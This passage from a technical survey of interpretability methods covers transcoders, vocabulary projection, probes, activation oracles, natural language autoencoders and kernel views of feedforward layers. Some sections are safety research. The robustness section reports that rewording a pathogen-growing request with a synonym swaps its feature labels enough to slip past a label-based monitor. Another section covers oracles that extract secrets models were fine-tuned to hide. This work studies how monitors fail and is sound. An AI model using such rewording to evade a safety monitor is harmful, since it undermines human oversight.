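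On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons alone had a higher reconstruction error than always predicting the average. Adding one trained linear map to each layer's pruned output brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, although the reconstruction error remained higher. Further corrections reduced that error without improving the predictions, which suggests that some of what a transcoder reconstructs makes little difference to the model's behaviour.

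This comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map's training loss included the KL divergence and the standard transcoder loss does not. It still shows that the most active neurons retain enough information to predict the model's output well. The ranking was different in attribution graphs, where the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons at practical levels of sparsity, though Top-K transcoders did not.

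Transcoder features represented specific phrases better than neurons did. The researchers took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and found the single transcoder feature and the single neuron that best detected each pair. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each one contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of pairs with transcoder features and for none with neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7% and 0.6%. Another Qwen transcoder reached only 2.6%, although its features detected the pairs about as accurately.

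Standard probing tests can miss this difference. On 113 classification tasks, the best single neuron did slightly better on average than the best transcoder feature in all eight models tested. A neuron can detect a property just by being more active when the property is present, even if it responds more strongly to something else, as it evidently did for the word pairs.

Transcoder features were also more consistent than neurons at moderate activation strengths. In one test, a language model read texts that activated each of two features, then decided which feature a new text belonged to. When the texts came only from the strongest activations, it did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features, but it did noticeably worse with neurons when the texts came from the full range of activations. In another example, a prompt asked for the translation of the Russian word for "red". Three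 neurons responded to the word, but none was specific to red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons represented the colour more cleanly.

The case against transcoders is therefore strongest for late layers and strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski mostly used English text and base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They ran only preliminary tests on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small feedforward layers. They relied on automated measures of interpretability, and their test of faithfulness compares derivatives without checking the effects of larger changes. They are also unsure whether the model itself uses the features for word pairs and colours, or the transcoder assembles them from information the model handles in some other way.

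### Accurate but unfaithful replacements

A replacement network can give the right output through the wrong computation. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in all the training text. A transcoder that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ has zero error on that text but uses the wrong input. Changing $x_1$ alone would reveal the mistake. Comparing derivatives would also reveal it, because when both are active the derivatives are $(1,0)$ for the neuron and $(0,1)$ for the transcoder, giving a Jacobian alignment of zero. Readable labels would not reveal it, since the labels for $x_2$ might be just as clear. Ladner and Althoff cite work by Heap and colleagues, who found that autoencoders trained on models with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models.

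Lange and colleagues (2026) argue that cross-layer transcoders are especially prone to this because skipping steps lowers their training loss. Suppose layer 1 of a model computes feature $A$, and layer 2 reads $A$ and computes feature $B$. Per-layer transcoders need two active features for this. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single feature in layer 1 that writes both outputs, which halves the number of active features without increasing the error. Its graph then shows one step where the model takes two. If an analyst erases $A$ from the residual stream after layer 1, the original model stops producing $B$, but the replacement model still writes it.

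The shortcut works only if features in the earlier layer can predict the later layer's output, so a step that depends on new information from attention would be harder to skip. Defenders of cross-layer transcoders can also reply that merging a chain is the purpose of the design. When five layers amplify the same feature, a graph with one node is easier to read and may lose nothing important. That reply is reasonable when layers repeat the same work but much weaker when the later layer computes something new, and the graph doesn't distinguish the two cases.

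Shabalin and Piotrowski see indirect evidence of unfaithful cross-layer connections in two small cross-layer transcoders. The more of its output a feature sent to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in its own layer, with correlations between $-0.59$ and $-0.93$. However, a feature that correctly summarized several layers wouldn't resemble a single neuron either, so tests that change the original model's activations would be more decisive.

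Ladner and Althoff approach faithfulness formally and ask for the largest error over a whole region of inputs. They call a transcoder $\delta$-equivalent to its layer on a set $\mathcal H$ if

$$\lVert \text{FF}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\rVert_{\infty}\le\delta \quad\text{for every } x\in\mathcal H ,$$

which means that no coordinate of the error is larger than $\delta$. For an autoencoder, $x$ itself takes the place of $\text{FF}(x)$. The set $\mathcal H$ surrounds the activations that a sentence produces when synonyms replace its words. An attack that searches for bad inputs gives a lower bound on the smallest valid $\delta$, and a verification program proves an upper bound.

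In GPT-2, the errors were substantial in every layer and larger in later layers. At layer 1, the proven bound for the autoencoder was just under 1, about as much as the synonyms changed the residual stream itself. Errors were generally larger for transcoders. The autoencoder here reconstructs the residual stream, which is easier than predicting a feedforward layer's output, so the larger transcoder errors don't conflict with the Sparse Transformer result.

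They also tested how the 20 most active features change when a sentence is reworded. They measured overlap as the number of features in both top-20 lists divided by the number in either. After an attack replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap in the worst layer of GPT-2 was 0.27 for the autoencoder and 0.70 for the transcoder. In Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.62 for the autoencoder and 0.46 for the transcoder. In one example, features about growing a pathogen were replaced by features about workplace culture, so an auditor relying on the feature labels would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

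A change in features doesn't by itself show that a replacement is unfaithful, as Ladner and Althoff acknowledge. Single-word substitutions changed GPT-2's own next-token prediction in 21% of cases, and a faithful replacement has to change when the model does. Dictionary synonyms can also alter the meaning of a sentence. The bound on $\delta$ is better evidence because it compares the replacement with the model on the same input, though the region it covers may include vectors that no sentence produces. The guarantees apply to one layer at a time, and the regions are still too small to combine the guarantees into one for the whole model.

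When Ladner and Althoff retrained a GPT-2 autoencoder with a loss that penalizes the largest possible error over a region, the proven bound on that error fell by about 90%. The autoencoder also became sparser, with 14 active features on average. Yet they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive the attacks, probably because GPT-2 itself is fragile.

Researchers who use attribution graphs can reply that error nodes make up for the transcoder's mistakes on the prompt being studied, and that experiments like Hanna and Ameisen's can test the features on typical inputs. Ladner and Althoff object that correcting each input separately partly defeats the purpose of finding a mechanism. Still, a corrected graph and a successful intervention may be enough to explain one answer. A monitor that uses feature labels to block dangerous requests needs more than that, because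 people will choose their wording to get past it.

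## Decoders that turn activations and weights into words

A readout decoder turns a vector, such as a neuron's outgoing weights or a whole activation, into tokens, a label or sentences. Researchers now have several such methods, and the quality of a feature label depends on the method that produced it. These methods are often just called decoders, but they are different from the decoder of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, which is a matrix with one output direction per feature.

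### Projecting a vector onto the vocabulary

A language model scores each possible next token $w$ by taking the dot product of the final residual stream vector with a learned vector $e_w$. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Every layer writes to the same stream, so an analyst can also take the dot product of $e_w$ with a neuron's outgoing vector $V_m$. If the neuron has activation $c_m$, it directly adds

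$$c_m\,(e_w\cdot V_m)$$

to the score of $w$, leaving aside the final normalization. The dot product depends only on the weights, so an analyst can rank the whole vocabulary by it without running the model.

Suppose $V_m=(1,-1)$, and the vocabulary has four words that are equally likely (0.25 each) before the neuron acts.

| Word | $e_w$ | $e_w\cdot V_m$ | Probability if $c_m=1$ | Probability if $c_m=-1$ |
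|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, −1) | 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| coffee | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| cup | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Monday | (0, 1) | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

The top of the list suggests the label "hot drinks". When $c_m=1$, "cup" becomes less likely even though its score rises, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores and the scores of the two drinks rise more. When the activation is negative, the same neuron promotes "Monday". A ReLU neuron never has a negative activation, but in SwiGLU layers about half of the strong activations are negative, so an analyst should read both ends of the list.

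The vocabulary also limits which concepts the list can express, since many take more than one token. To handle these, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) derives a direction for each candidate phrase from the phrase's text and measures how well an activation matches it.

### What the value vectors of two models promoted

Geva and colleagues' 2020 study of key–value memories compared each value vector's top token with the actual next token and found few matches. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, instead asked whether each vector's top tokens had anything in common. They sampled ten value vectors per layer from the same Wikipedia model and from the 12-layer GPT-2. Graduate students read the top 30 tokens for each vector and marked any pattern that covered at least four of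 them. One GPT-2 vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", along with "burgers" and "sushi".

The table gives the share of top tokens that fitted a pattern. The figures for whole layer outputs leave out patterns made up of punctuation and very common words.

| Vectors projected | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors | 55% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 23% | 16% |
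| Whole layer outputs | 20% | 12% |

The comparison with random vectors greatly strengthens the case for value vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the only patterns in the random vectors were personal names, which make up a large part of that model's vocabulary. The bottom row shows that the top tokens of the layer's whole output, which is what the layer adds to the stream, were no easier to interpret than those of random vectors. Geva and colleagues take this as a reason to split the output into neurons, but it also makes it hard to work out what the layer did from the readable parts.

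The 2022 results also count against the earlier conjecture that a layer often works as a veto. They cover the ten largest neuron contributions in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. These neurons gave a mean score of 1.3 to tokens that the layer permanently moved to first place and 0.1 to tokens that lost first place, so the losing tokens were mostly overtaken rather than pushed down. In the last few layers, however, some scores for the leading token were strongly negative.

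In a causal test, the researchers picked ten GPT-2 value vectors that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but the text became somewhat less fluent. Ten vectors chosen by an automatic toxicity score reduced the share only to 52.7%. The test shows that value vectors can steer the output as their token lists suggest, though the researchers set the activations themselves.

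### Early layers and the tuned lens

An analyst can also project the whole residual stream partway through the model, a technique called the logit lens. This amounts to setting the output of every later layer to zero, so it works poorly when later layers change the stream substantially. Suppose the neuron in the toy example is in an early layer, and later layers respond to its $(1,-1)$ by adding $(-2,2)$. The stream then ends up with $(-1,1)$, which promotes "Monday" over "tea". The projection correctly gives the neuron's direct effect, which is the opposite of its total effect.

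Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, identified two sources of error when the logit lens is applied to real models. Later layers add vectors whose average isn't zero, and the model may rely on that average as a constant. The directions that carry information also change from layer to layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no plausible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

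The tuned lens corrects for both by inserting a trained translation before the projection. For a stream vector $h$ at layer $\ell$, it computes

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell),$$

where the rows of $W_U$ are the vectors $e_w$. Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ until the resulting probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final ones. The tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens, with less systematic preference for particular tokens.

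Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on the same directions as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's predictions, then removed those directions from the model's residual stream. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that was important for the lens was also important for the model.

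An analyst could project $A_\ell V_m$ onto the vocabulary instead of $V_m$ to estimate a feedforward neuron's total effect rather than its direct effect. But $A_\ell$ captures correlations between directions and final predictions, which may not be causal. If two directions always occur together and later layers use only one, training can make $A_\ell$ attribute part of that direction's effect to the other. The resulting list of tokens is therefore a hypothesis to test by ablation.

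### Probes and information the model may not use

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property such as grammatical number from a model's activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares probes to thermometers placed in the hidden layers. A probe can show that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it.

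Suppose two coordinates of the residual stream both equal 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, and later layers read only the first. A probe on the second coordinate is always right, but erasing that coordinate doesn't change the output. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021, tests whether a model uses the information by erasing it and measuring how much worse the model performs.

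Comparing a probe trained on a feedforward layer's input with one trained on its output can also help isolate what the layer does. The output depends only on the input, so the layer can't add information about the text, but it can make information easier to read. For example, no linear probe can separate the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, whose coordinates have the same sign, from $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The bilinear neuron $x_1x_2$ gives 1 for the first pair and $-1$ for the second, so a linear probe on its activation can separate them. A gap like this between the probes is evidence that the layer computed the probed property, though later layers may not use it.

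### Describing neurons and features automatically

Probing starts from a property and looks for it in the activations, whereas automatic description starts from a neuron or feature and looks for the property. A language model summarizes the neuron, usually from the passages that activate it most, and then uses the summary to predict the neuron's activity on new passages, as in SAEBench's description test. The summary's score measures how well the predictions match the real activations.

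The score depends a lot on which new passages are used. Suppose a neuron's activations are 8 on "Monday", 2 on "Tuesday" and 0 on both "coffee" and "run". The description "Monday" predicts 8, 0, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.97 with the actual activations. The description "days of the week" predicts 8, 8, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.76. If the test leaves out "Tuesday", both descriptions score 1. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this labelling step as the slowest part of interpreting an autoencoder and the point where the process becomes less reliable.

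Even a perfect score shows only that a description predicts when the neuron is active. Liu and Deng (2026) object in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that such a description doesn't specify what would change in the model if the feature were switched off. Their alternative uses only weights, without sample text or a second language model. WeightLens, an earlier method, also derives descriptions from weights.

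Liu and Deng make two lists of tokens for each feature. Projecting the feature's encoder direction onto the input embeddings shows which tokens would activate it, and projecting its decoder direction onto the output vocabulary shows which tokens it promotes. A list counts as coherent if its top tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and a few tokens stand out from the rest. One feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

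In the two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features had a coherent output list, with fewer in the middle layers than at either end. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none did in the first layers, but over half did in the last. Coherent input lists followed the reverse pattern and had almost disappeared after the first third of the model. Projecting only onto the output vocabulary will therefore miss early features that have a clear meaning on the input side. The percentages depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set partly by inspection.

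They also switched features off while the model ran. Removing a feature with a coherent list changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a comparable feature without one. The weights already imply a direct effect of this kind, but the experiment shows that later layers don't cancel it.

The same projections work for a feedforward neuron, with $K_m$ in place of the encoder direction and $V_m$ in place of the decoder direction. But Liu and Deng note that an earlier attempt to explain ordinary neurons by the tokens they predict generally did worse than its baseline, which they attribute to polysemanticity. Token lists also miss features that work mainly by changing where the next layer attends.

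### Decoders that answer questions

A language model can learn to take activations as input and answer questions about them. *LatentQA*, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, introduced this approach in 2024, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained it on a wider range of data. Their oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, and the method adds an activation $v$ to the oracle's own vector $h$ at each placeholder:

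$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for up to 20 tokens before or after the point where the activation came from.

The main tests used models with secrets that the oracle had never encountered in training. In the Taboo test, each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On Llama 3.3 70B, it identified hidden instructions 59% of the time, against 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle.

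An oracle could do well on easier tasks by reconstructing the input text from the activation and then answering from the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raised this objection and tested it with models that had learned invented facts about fictional people. The prompt contained only a person's name, so the text couldn't supply the answer, and earlier LatentQA decoders did not do statistically significantly better than chance. In Karvonen and colleagues' version of the test, oracles for open models got about 14% of answers right, compared with 5% without training, so they do extract some information that isn't in the text. But they miss most of what the fine-tuned models learned, since those models answered over 80% correctly when asked directly.

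Activation oracles also give wrong answers as readily as right ones. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. For free-text answers, the best method was to sample twenty answers and measure how often they agreed. If an auditor can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one works better.

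### Decoders trained by reconstruction

Question-answering decoders need training examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two language models together. A verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and a reconstructor turns the description back into a vector. Both learn to minimize

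$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2 ,$$

where AR is the reconstructor. Nothing in this loss requires readable or true descriptions, and early runs without preparation sometimes produced garbled text. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned both models on summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation.

For three Claude models, the trained systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French lowered this figure only slightly, so the descriptions probably didn't rely on a hidden code. But they contained false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. The descriptions were more accurate about broad themes than about details. For example, a description might correctly identify Korean historical records but name a source the text never mentioned.

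Editing a description gives a causal test. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's description mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's residual stream. The steering worked about half the time, sometimes with odd results.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the measure only compares vectors and never checks the description's claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently. His descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes classified the same activations more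 accurately than his decoder did. A description can evidently identify an activation without accurately describing what it represents.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that as training continued on Qwen3-8B, reconstruction kept improving but the descriptions became worse at mentioning plausible steps in mathematical reasoning and at revealing when a book was written. Rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones in a short final phase made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

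The same study has some of the best evidence that these descriptions are useful. Qwen was better at judging a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. But training past an early stage did not make the descriptions any better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about this causal question.

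### What verbal decoders reveal about the feedforward layer

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* observes that most verbal decoders read the residual stream. The stream is a sum that doesn't preserve which layer contributed each part, so a decoder that receives only the sum can't be used to isolate the feedforward layer's contribution.

An analyst could give the decoder only the feedforward output, which is the stream after the layer minus the stream before it. Decoders trained on ordinary activations sometimes work on differences between activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted an original model's activations from those of its Taboo versions, and the descriptions revealed the secret word for most of them. But those differences are between two models, and a single layer's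 output may be quite unlike them.

Suppression is likely to be a particular problem, because a description of a feedforward output might leave out whatever the layer suppressed. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues described vectors built by adding and subtracting word activations, the descriptions usually named the result but rarely the subtracted word. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders also rescale every vector to a standard length, so a layer that added almost nothing could get as rich a description as one that changed the stream completely.

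Ablation would avoid some of these problems. An analyst could subtract the layer's output, or a single neuron's $c_mV_m$, from the stream and compare many descriptions of the vector before and after. If a claim reliably disappears, that layer or neuron probably supplied the information behind it. The analyst would still have to examine the weights to find out how it did so.

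## Kernels and geometry constructed by the analyst

An analyst can relate two inputs by running a feedforward layer on each and comparing the results. The comparison may use the layer's activations, derivatives or training history. All of these give numbers for pairs of inputs, but only some of the numbers predict the effect of changing an input, a weight or the training data.

### Comparing hidden activations

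Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector of a layer's neuron activations on input $x$. Then

$$k(x,y) = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)$$

is, like the dot product of two outputs, a kernel in the strict sense. The inputs can be two tokens in one text or two tokens from unrelated texts.

For a ReLU layer with random weights, the kernel has a closed form. Suppose every incoming weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\theta$ be the angle between $x$ and $y$. As the number of neurons grows, the kernel divided by that number approaches

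$$\kappa(x,y) = \frac{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

This is half of the arc-cosine kernel studied in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (Cho and Saul, 2011). For weights with another variance, the formula in *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* (2018) multiplies the result by that variance.

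For unit vectors, $\kappa$ is 0.5 at 0 degrees, 0.159 at 90 degrees and 0 at 180 degrees. It is 0 for opposite inputs because no neuron is active on both. It is positive for perpendicular inputs because a quarter of the neurons are active on both, and the products of their ReLU activations are never negative, so they can't cancel in the sum. The hidden activations for perpendicular inputs therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.32, so finding that value in a trained layer isn't evidence that the layer relates the two inputs.

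The kernel describes similarity between inputs, not how the forward pass computes its output. The layer processes each input separately, so changing $y$ alters the kernel value without affecting the layer's output at $x$. The kernel also doesn't depend on the outgoing weights, so setting them all to zero would remove the neurons' contribution to the output but leave every value of $k$ unchanged.

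The kernel does, however, predict the effect of training. If a training step on $y$ changes the outgoing weights, the output at $x$ changes in proportion to $k(x,y)$.

### Affinity with training examples

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) extends this idea to a whole training run, using a result from the 1960s that applies to any linear map trained by gradient descent. The derivation below writes vectors as columns.

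1. At training step $t$, the map receives an input $x_t$ and returns $Wx_t$.
2. The gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is the gradient with respect to the map's output, multiplied by $x_t^{\top}$. The training step therefore adds $e_t x_t^{\top}$ to $W$, where the error vector $e_t$ is minus the learning rate times the gradient with respect to the output.
3. After $T$ examples, $W = W_0 + \sum_t e_t x_t^{\top}$, where $W_0$ is the initial matrix.
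4. For a new input $x$, the output is

$$Wx = W_0x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(x_t\cdot x).$$

The training inputs act as keys and the error vectors act as values. The score $x_t\cdot x$ is an affinity between a training example and the present input. If the present input is perpendicular to every training input, training has no effect on the map's output.

A feedforward layer contains two such maps. For the incoming weights, the $x_t$ are the vectors that the layer received during training. For the outgoing weights, they are hidden activations, so the score is almost the kernel above, except that the training example's activations are computed with the weights at step $t$ and the present input's with the final weights.

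The formula is exact for plain gradient descent. Momentum and weight decay change the coefficients. Adam, a common optimizer for transformers, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so its updates no longer have the form of an error vector times an input.

A small example shows what the formula can predict. Take a map with one output and weights that start at zero, a squared-error loss (halved, as usual) and a learning rate of 0.5. It learns first from $x_1=(1,0)$ with target 1, then from $x_2=(1,1)$ with target 0. The errors are $e_1=0.5$ and $e_2=-0.25$, and the final weights are $(0.25,-0.25)$. For the new input $(2,1)$, the contributions are

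| Training example | Error $e_t$ | Score $x_t\cdot x$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 |
| $x_2$ | −0.25 | 3 | −0.75 |

The output is 0.25. Subtracting the first update from the finished weights removes its contribution and changes the output to $-0.75$. Training without $x_1$ would instead give a final output of 0, because the weights would still be zero when $x_2$ arrived and the error on $x_2$ would be zero too. The dual form therefore predicts the effect of removing an update, which can differ from the effect of training without the example. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate the second effect by also using the curvature of the loss.

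### What the training affinities revealed

Irie and colleagues recorded the input to every linear map while training a network with two hidden layers on the MNIST digits. Training took 3,000 steps of 128 images, so each map had 384,000 stored inputs. For each test image, they added up its scores with the training images of each digit and noted which digit had the highest total.

When the network classified the test image correctly, that digit was the right one 75% of the time for the first map and 85% for the last. When the network was wrong, the digit matched the network's answer 50% of the time for the first map and 60% for the last, compared with about 10% by chance. The affinities therefore carry information about the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

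But these totals leave out the error vectors, which are part of the exact formula. A training image that the network already classified confidently and correctly has an error near zero, so it contributes almost nothing to the exact result, however high its score. Weighting each score by the length of its error vector showed no consistent pattern, presumably because a length has no sign.

A second experiment showed how later training can interfere with earlier training. The researchers trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothing, using the same ten output labels. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. It classified one clear "1" as a "3", and in the last map, dresses, which had the label 3, had the highest total score for that image. Removing the clothing terms from every map would restore the earlier performance exactly, because it would undo the second phase of training.

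They also trained a small recurrent language model on WikiText-2. For "Her principal" in a passage about a warship, the strongest matches were "Her main", "Her secondary" and "Her primary" in other articles about warships. A similar phrase from an article about a singer was not among them. The result is encouraging, but there are few published examples and none comes from a transformer.

Applying the method to a finished model requires a record of its training run. Irie and colleagues point out that the expansion of a weight matrix is also not unique. Garcia and colleagues' Hebbian theorem rewrote a layer as a memory of inputs it might never have processed. The dual form gives better evidence of what shaped the layer because its terms come from the actual updates.

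### The neural tangent kernel

The dual form treats each linear map separately. The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, covers a whole network. For a network with one output $f$ and parameters $W_\mu$, it is

$$K(x,x') = \sum_\mu \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial W_\mu}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial W_\mu}.$$

A gradient step on $x'$ moves each parameter in proportion to its derivative at $x'$, and that movement changes $f(x)$ in proportion to its derivative at $x$. To first order, the total change is

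$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}\,K(x,x'),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ is the loss. The tangent kernel therefore predicts an intervention by construction, provided that the training step is small.

For one ReLU layer with a single output and random weights, scaled in the usual way, the kernel has two parts:

$$K(x,y) = \kappa(x,y) + (x\cdot y)\,\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi}.$$

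The first part comes from the outgoing weights and is the hidden-activation kernel. The second comes from the incoming weights, and the fraction in it is the share of neurons active on both inputs. *Neighborhood Sampling Does Not Learn the Same Graph Neural Network* (2025) gives closed forms for both averages, which for unit vectors are as follows.

| Angle | Neurons active on both | Hidden-activation kernel | Tangent kernel |
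|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50% | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 60° | 33% | 0.304 | 0.471 |
| 90° | 25% | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 120° | 17% | 0.054 | −0.029 |
| 180° | 0% | 0 | 0 |

At 120 degrees, the two kernels have opposite signs. A step that raises the output on one input slightly lowers it on the other, even though the two inputs' activations have a positive inner product.

The theory becomes much stronger if $K$ stays constant throughout training. The effects of all the steps then form a geometric series, and the trained network computes

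$$f(x) = K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,Y,$$

where $X$ contains the training inputs and $Y$ their targets, and the initial output is left out. Lin (2026), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, reviews the derivation and its assumptions. The loss is the squared error, and the parameters move so little that a first-order approximation is accurate at every step. Researchers can arrange this by making a network much wider than it is deep and scaling its initial weights to match.

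The usual criticism is that these assumptions exclude the learning interpretability researchers most want to explain, because training barely changes the hidden features if the kernel is constant. Lin agrees that realistic models are usually outside this regime.

The empirical tangent kernel hypothesis keeps the regression formula but calculates the kernel from the trained network. *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, a post on the same work, stresses that this hypothesis differs from the theorem. The final kernel can reflect features that training created, so the usual criticism doesn't rule out the hypothesis. It has held in some experiments, but there is no general proof, and researchers don't yet know when it holds.

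### Kernels summed over a training run

Another response is to let the kernel change and add it up over training. In Domingos's *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), this sum is the path kernel:

$$K_{\text{path}}(x,x_i) = \int K_t(x,x_i)\,dt,$$

where $K_t$ is the tangent kernel at time $t$. Suppose training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. Each training example then changes the output at $x$ at a rate equal to its error at that moment times $K_t(x,x_i)$. Integrating over time gives

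$$f(x) = b(x) + \sum_i a_i\,K_{\text{path}}(x,x_i),$$

where $b$ is the initial network and $a_i$ is the average error on example $i$, weighted by the tangent kernel.

The result doesn't require a wide network or a constant kernel, but the weights in $a_i$ depend on $x$, while an ordinary kernel machine has one fixed coefficient for each training example. Suppose example $i$ has an error of 1 in the first half of training and 0 in the second. Its tangent kernel with input $x$ is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, and its tangent kernel with input $x'$ is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. Both inputs have the same path kernel with the example, yet the example affects the output only at $x$. The path kernel alone therefore doesn't measure influence, which also depends on when the errors occur.

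Real training also takes finite steps, which don't follow the gradient field exactly. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) derives an exact kernel for each step by comparing the training gradients at the start of the step with the test input's gradient along the straight line to the new weights. A model trained for $N$ steps is then an ensemble of $N$ kernel machines. This removes the approximation but requires the whole training path. Like the dual form, both versions describe the training run that took place, not what a run without one example would have produced.

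### Looking for features in the tangent kernel

Lin used the empirical tangent kernel to look for a network's features. The method calculates $K$ for every pair of points in a dataset and finds the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. An eigenvector has one number for each data point, so Lin could compare it with a known feature's strength on the same points. A sharp drop in the eigenvalues suggests how many eigenvectors matter.

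The first test used a toy model of superposition, which has to reproduce 50 features after passing them through a smaller hidden layer, such as one with 10 or 40 dimensions. In every case tested, the eigenvalues fell sharply after the 50th. An earlier drop separated the features that the model could reconstruct from those it couldn't. The top eigenvectors also matched the 50 features almost one to one, whether or not the model used superposition.

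That match depended on how strongly Lin rescaled the kernel to allow for the model's loss, which gives some features more weight than others. At the strength the theory suggests, the eigenvectors matched mainly the high-weight features. All 50 features became visible when Lin reduced the strength to 0.3. The task was also favourable, because the model has one output for each feature and the kernel table had a separate block for each output.

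In the second test, a network with one hidden layer learned to add two numbers modulo 29, so that 20 plus 15 gives 6. Its 512 neurons square their inputs, which makes the layer a special case of a bilinear layer. After fitting the training examples, the network went abruptly from 0% to 100% accuracy on new ones, a transition known as grokking. Researchers already knew the solution it learns, which represents each number $a$ by 28 waves, a cosine $\cos(2\pi ka/29)$ and the matching sine at each of 14 frequencies $k$.

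The eigenvalues dropped sharply twice, each time after a group of 56. The first group matched the waves for the two separate numbers, and the second matched the waves for their sum and difference. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the first group scored 27.5 for the waves of the first number, and the second scored 26.5 for the waves of the sum. Random directions scored about 1.8. To match individual eigenvectors with individual waves, Lin had to rotate the eigenvectors within each group, using knowledge of which waves the group contained.

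The first group isn't evidence of what the network learned, because it was already present before training. Lin explains that the first layer's part of the kernel is zero unless two examples share a number, and the symmetry of addition then makes waves the natural eigenvectors. The match with waves therefore reflects the data and the architecture. The second group is better evidence because its drop appeared at the moment of grokking, although its eigenvectors turned towards the waves gradually, before and after the transition.

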